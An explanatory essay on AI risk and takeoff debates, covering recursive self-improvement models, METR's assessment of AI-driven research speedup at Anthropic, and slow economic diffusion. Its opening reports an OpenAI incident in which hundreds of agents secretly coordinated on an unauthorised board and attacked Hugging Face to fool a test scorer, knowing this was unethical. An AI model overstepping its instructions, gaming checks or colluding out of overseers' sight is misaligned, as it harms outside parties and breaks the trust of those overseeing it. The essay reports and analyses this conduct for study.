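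In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to communicate on a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale to the public.

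The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They thought an automated scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw, and they hoped that information held by Hugging Face would help them fool it. Stealing the answers seems to have mattered less. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and were generally inclined to help one another.

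How widespread this behaviour was depends on which agents one counts. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the agents OpenAI launched, but most of the others never found the board, so nobody knows what they would have done. Among 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. At least one refused, calling another agent's actions malicious in its reasoning. A reader quotes that reasoning in a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* and asks for the agent to be honoured by name.

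These findings rely on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators had to use it because they had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 very long records. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that the model misled them.

### Did the agents have goals of their own?

The agents could have acted as this account describes without wanting anything that would outlast the test. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply after the break-in turned up nothing useful about the scorer, although many agents had also finished their runs by then. Agents seeking power for its own sake would have had a reason to keep their access. A reader of Ajeya Cotra's personal account, first published on Planned Obsolescence, suggested simply that the system was trying very hard to complete its task.

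"Its task" is ambiguous here, however, because the agents sought a passing score by means that their instructions ruled out. Under those instructions, each agent had to use only the intended flaw or it would fail. Training may have taught the agents to value the score over the instruction, but the investigation did not examine how the behaviour arose.

Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, which is hard to explain as the pursuit of an individual score. The sacrifice was sometimes small, because agents recruiting volunteers looked for ones with little budget left, and one recruiter argued that its target had no score left to lose. An OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. The agents may have been applying that habit where nobody wanted it, which would not amount to having a goal of their own.

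The distinction made little difference to Hugging Face. The argument from instrumental convergence assumes only that a system persistently pursues some aim, and the aim of passing a test was enough to lead to a large attack on an outside company. The incident is weaker evidence for the risk of a permanent takeover, which would require aims that outlast a single job or jobs that last much longer than a few days. Cotra still called it "a major warning shot".

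A more reassuring interpretation is that the test was at fault. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of its targets can't be attacked through the specified flaw, so OpenAI had given many agents an impossible task, plenty of time and a reason to cheat. The test was also about hacking, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally limit GPT-5.6 Sol's use for cyberattacks. Better tests would probably have prevented this particular attack. But ordinary jobs also include impossible tasks. A manager who asks an agent to book a sold-out flight needs it to tell her the flight is full instead of breaking into the airline's computers. OpenAI has also said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, so the problem wasn't confined to one badly designed test.

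### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would show what caused the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants outsiders to be able to examine, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies address the causes. If OpenAI could remove the rewards for cheating and get an equally capable model that reported when a task was impossible, the drive to succeed by any means would look like a training mistake. Yudkowsky's side would have a much stronger case if every method that made models good at long tasks also made them look for ways around their instructions.

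Researchers could test this by giving successive models the same mix of possible and impossible tasks, in settings the models can't distinguish from real work. In OpenAI's test of whether models would attack the surrounding security systems, the more capable Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. This early result favours the optimists, but a single test can't show that the improvement will hold elsewhere.

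Companies would also have to sell such systems at scale. If an agent overstepped its instructions once in 100,000 tasks, and customers gave it 10 million tasks a day, it would overstep 100 times a day. Most of those cases might be trivial, but the acceptable rate depends on how bad the worst ones are. Buyers would also have to accept an agent that sometimes gives up. If they prefer a rival that always finishes the task, companies will have a reason to train for the persistence that the agents showed in July.

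## How fast strength could grow and take effect

Two people can agree on a definition of AGI, and even on when it will arrive, and still disagree about how quickly AI will improve once AI systems do much of the research, and how quickly better AI will change work and politics. The first speed affects how much time researchers have to run experiments and retrain models to learn why agents overstep their instructions. The second determines how long everyone else has to adjust.

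### From Good to Chalmers

In 1965, I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes Good's conclusion that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

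Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because every machine could design a better successor, as he said, without ability ever passing a fixed limit. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 1, the second 1.5 and the third 1.75, with each gain half the size of the last. No machine in this series reaches 2.

David Chalmers set out the argument more carefully in *The Singularity* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

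1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Together, the premises imply that there will be AI++, but each holds only "absent defeaters", such as a catastrophic war or a decision not to build the machines.

Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that people will probably create AI by a method they can extend. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't easily adjust the process to produce something much cleverer. Engineers who had written a program with human-level intelligence could improve it or run it on a faster computer. The third premise needs the stronger assumption that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine could design one 10% more intelligent than itself, the 25th successor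 would be almost 11 times as intelligent as the first machine. Chalmers knew that returns might diminish, and his argument doesn't show that they won't.

### A model of self-improvement

A simple model shows what the argument depends on. Let $X$ be all the research done so far and $A$ the ability of the best AI. Suppose that each doubling of $X$ produces $r$ doublings of $A$, and that AI does the research at a rate proportional to its ability:

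$$A=kX^{r},\qquad \frac{dX}{dt}=cA$$

Here $k$ and $c$ are constants. To double $A$, the AI has to multiply $X$ by $2^{1/r}$. Each doubling of ability therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much new research as the one before. But the AI doing this research is twice as able at every stage, so it works twice as fast. If $T_n$ is the time taken by the $n$th doubling, then

$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n}=\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}=2^{(1-r)/r}$$

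The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

| $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 years |

Good's premise is true in all three cases, since every generation builds a better one, but progress speeds up only in the first. With $r$ at 1.2, the formula predicts infinite ability after about nine years. Some factor the model leaves out would have to slow growth before then.

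The most important omissions are computing power and experiments. A researcher usually has to train a model to find out whether an idea works, and a cleverer researcher doesn't make the chips run faster. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting improvement in research. If training and testing a new generation takes three months, and each generation doubles ability, no doubling can take less than three months, however quickly the AI thinks.

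Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe another way for growth to stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, training would still need half as much computing power as before. Progress would come in a spurt and then stop until AI learned to improve the second process too. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the farmer can learn little about the rest of the tree from a large early harvest.

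### Yudkowsky and Christiano on takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. According to Sarma and colleagues, Bostrom called takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic definition, in which takeoff is slow if the world's output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output takes about 23 years to double at 3% annual growth, and doubling it in four years would require about 19%. Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore involve economic growth that most people would consider extremely fast.

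He expects this because weaker versions of a technology usually come first. Before any AI can make research a hundred times faster, another will make it twice as fast, and companies will use it. Yudkowsky expects a more abrupt change. He has compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile, where a reaction dies out if each fission causes, on average, slightly less than one further fission, and grows rapidly if it causes slightly more than one. A similarly small improvement could raise AI's $r$ from just below 1 to just above it. He also points out that human brains resemble chimpanzee brains in most respects, yet only humans have been to the Moon.

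Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology. Companies select AI for usefulness at every stage, so he expects fewer large gains to go unnoticed until the end. This answers the comparison with chimpanzees well, but it doesn't rule out a threshold in AI research itself.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about where safety work should start. If one project could pull far ahead within weeks, its developers would need a reliable way to control a superintelligence before they began, and Yudkowsky now wants governments to halt development because nobody has such a method. Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on people's judgments of its behaviour, expects a slower takeoff. On that view, it makes sense to improve such methods on today's models and use each generation to help oversee the next. He doesn't think a slow takeoff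 would be safe, though, because companies might hand over more and more decisions to systems whose aims they only partly understood, with no single event to alarm them.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that good ideas become harder to find. For example, he cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, which found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took 18 times as much research effort by the 2010s as it had in the early 1970s. If AI research is similar, each improvement will be harder than the last. Thorstad adds that physical limits and bottlenecks will slow progress, and that a claim as extraordinary as an intelligence explosion needs very strong evidence.

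But the chip example can also support the other side. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of the transistor count, so $r$ was roughly 5. Ideas became much harder to find, but not nearly enough to prevent an explosion in the simple model. No explosion happened because people still had to do most of the research, and their number grew slowly.

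This doesn't show that AI will have an $r$ of 5. Chipmakers also built larger and more expensive factories, and other industries have had much lower returns to research. Thorstad's demand for evidence is still reasonable, and the evidence has to come from AI research itself.

### What the feedback loop needs

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, have made one of the most detailed attempts to supply that evidence. They ask when AI progress would become a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. In simplified notation, their condition is

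$$r\times u\times s>1$$

- $r$ is the return to research, as in the simple model, with "ability" now meaning algorithmic efficiency: how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of performance.
- $u$ is the proportional rise in research effort that comes from a one-point rise in AI capability.
- $s$ is how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled every year, which makes $r$ about 1. They put $s$ at about 6.5. The condition therefore holds if $u$ is more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

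For AI progress to be self-sustaining, Claude Opus 4.8, which scores one point above Opus 4.7, would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did. Progress over a longer period suggests a smaller effect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI gave programmers no clear advantage. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that puts $u$ at around 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, though the feedback appears to be getting stronger.

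The conclusion depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of $r$. The next table keeps their other numbers and changes only the growth of algorithmic efficiency, using three estimates they cite.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | $r$ | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (training on text, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (training on text) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 7% |

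With the highest estimate, the threshold falls below 9%, and self-sustaining acceleration might already have begun. But if Claude had only doubled the engineers' productivity, $u$ would be a little over 4%, below every threshold in the table. The inputs may also have been growing faster than threefold, which would lower $r$. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months.

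The name for this process, "recursive self-improvement", causes further confusion. In a July note about the paper, METR (2026) observes that some people use the term for any feedback from AI into AI research, while others reserve it for fully autonomous improvement or for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Recursive self-improvement has already begun under the broad definition but not, at least in public, under the stricter ones. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

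### Evidence from inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

Those two findings are consistent. By Amdahl's law, if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. A rising share of automated work is therefore an early sign that research is speeding up, but a poor measure of how much.

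On 5 November, METR published an outside estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, after its staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models have improved at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speedup, and attributed most of it to AI. It saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

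The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower. METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is also tentative.

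Outsiders also can't check the most important evidence. According to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic had commissioned the assessment and was about to sell shares to the public. Investors might welcome signs of rapid progress, which is a reason for caution. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions because the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions mean that people who want to know how soon to prepare have to trust METR's judgment.

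Unreleased models made a large difference to the estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the findings, thezvi argues that the public models alone could fit a steady rate of progress with one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when the chart includes models that Anthropic had not released. This partly supports each side of the takeoff debate. Research sped up modestly before it sped up dramatically, as Christiano would expect, but much of the change happened where outsiders couldn't see it, as Yudkowsky feared.

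### Why staff surveys are weak evidence

Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model told METR that the model made them about 12 times as productive on average. That could be consistent with 1.9 times the progress, because if AI makes half of a company's research work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole goes about 1.85 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as work that hasn't kept up, and says it has become the constraint because Claude produces code so quickly.

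The employees could also be wrong. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now old, but the experiment shows how unreliable such impressions can be. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions.

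Records of output avoid this problem, but more output does not always mean more useful work. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues in a July 2026 note that each researcher's effective output has therefore more than doubled. He assumes that a line of the new code is worth as much as a line of the old, but an AI that writes 200 lines where a person would write 50 could account for much of the increase in merged code. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

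The possible acceleration has begun to affect judgments about safety. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. McCandlish said METR had also concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

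### How to settle the question of takeoff

The most useful measurement would be $u$ for each new generation of models. If a company gave a new model to half of its research teams, chosen at random, and the old one to the rest, it could see how much faster the first group made real advances. A speedup that kept growing from one generation to the next would be evidence for a rapid takeoff. If it levelled off while the models kept improving, that would suggest a bottleneck.

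Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they split their research budgets between people and computing power, and what share of their technical advances AI produces. As an easy check for a compute bottleneck, they suggest asking managers how much more progress their companies would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra computing power, then millions of AI researchers might not achieve much either.

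Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development. One of them, CORE-Bench, asks a model to reproduce the results of published papers. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and earned nearly full marks fifteen months later, but a model that can repeat an experiment may still be poor at choosing the next one.

Christiano's prediction of a slow takeoff would fail if AI doubled in ability every few weeks while the world economy was still growing at 3% a year. An economy that doubled in four years before AI began improving that fast would be strong evidence for it, though most of the time to prepare would have passed by then.

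### AGI by 2030, little effect on jobs until 2045

Even a very fast takeoff might leave most workplaces unchanged for a while. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between capability, deployment and social change. A capability exists once a system can do something, even if only inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when widely used products include that capability. Social change begins when the effects show up in productivity, employment or national security.

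A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts little effect on jobs until 2045 could use the same definition of AGI and both be right. Suppose a laboratory builds a system in 2030 that can do all of an accountant's work. Regulators and insurers take five years to accept accounts that no person has signed. Firms then spend a decade replacing their old software and reorganising their departments, and they let accountants retire without hiring new ones. Employment figures begin to change noticeably in 2045.

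A gap of 15 years wouldn't be unusual. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Software can spread much faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but signing up for a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a firm around one. People who expect rapid diffusion reply that AGI could do some of the rebuilding itself, for example by translating old records and training the staff. That could work in an office, but a hospital would still need permission and new equipment.

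### Adoption and productivity in 2026

Software development has changed fastest. According to The Next Web, the code-hosting site GitHub was receiving 275 million sets of changes a week by mid-2026, and Anthropic's Claude Code alone made 4.5% of the public ones. In a METR survey published in May, technical workers estimated that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, though this estimate is as open to doubt as Anthropic's staff polls.

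Most other firms have noticed much less. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The effects the executives expected over the next three years were also far smaller than those of an industrial revolution. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%. Because output would rise less than productivity, firms would need about 0.6% fewer workers.

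These figures leave out some benefits that no firm's accounts record, such as the help someone gets from a free chatbot in understanding a letter from her landlord. The same paper cites a study in which people said how much money they would want to give up AI chatbots. The total was far larger than the revenue of the companies that sell them.

Economists have also found that new technologies can reduce measured productivity before they raise it, a pattern known as the productivity J-curve. Firms first spend money on training and reorganisation, and the returns come later. Weak results in 2026 could therefore mean that AI isn't very useful to most firms, or that the returns on their spending haven't arrived yet.

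### Use inside the laboratory

These delays don't necessarily slow a developer that uses AI for its own research. It doesn't have to find customers or wait for a regulator, and its employees already know how to work with the models. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart showing that its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Over 250 working days, that would come to $150,000, as much as many people's salaries. The decades of delay that Narayanan and Kapoor expect in much of the economy are therefore a poor guide to the speed of AI research.

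A company could develop far more capable AI while employment figures looked normal, which is the strongest reason to distinguish how fast AI's capabilities grow from how fast they affect the economy. Some dangers arise before the economy changes. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues point out that AI agents doing research inside a laboratory have an insider's access to its code, data and models, so someone who took control of an agent could quietly influence later systems. Job losses leave more time to respond, which is why the earlier RAND report ties safety measures to new capabilities and labour policy to observed changes in the economy.

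A laboratory still depends on the outside world for money, chips and electricity. If its products sell badly, it may not be able to afford the next data centre. Data centres can also face local opposition, which led developers to cancel at least 20 projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Another possibility is that AI improves mainly at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and optimising code. Cunningham and colleagues think progress in these narrow abilities is more likely to accelerate in the near term than progress in broad ones. Laboratories could then make extraordinary progress on algorithms while AI remained mediocre at broader tasks such as managing a school.

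### How to settle the question of diffusion

Today's adoption figures can't show whether AI will spread quickly or slowly, because both sides expected something like them. Sarma and colleagues suspect that the question may stay open until people see how systems that are much more capable cope with the obstacles. In the meantime, researchers could record which tasks firms give to AI and link those records to the firms' output. When a much better model appeared, they could check whether firms adopted it faster than its predecessors. If hospitals and tax offices adopted it just as slowly, the obstacles would lie mostly in law, habit and equipment, and greater ability alone wouldn't remove them.

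The J-curve also leads to a prediction that researchers can test sooner. If it explains the weak results of 2026, the firms that spent most on retraining and reorganisation should pull ahead of their competitors within a few years. If they don't, unfinished investment can't explain AI's small effect on productivity.
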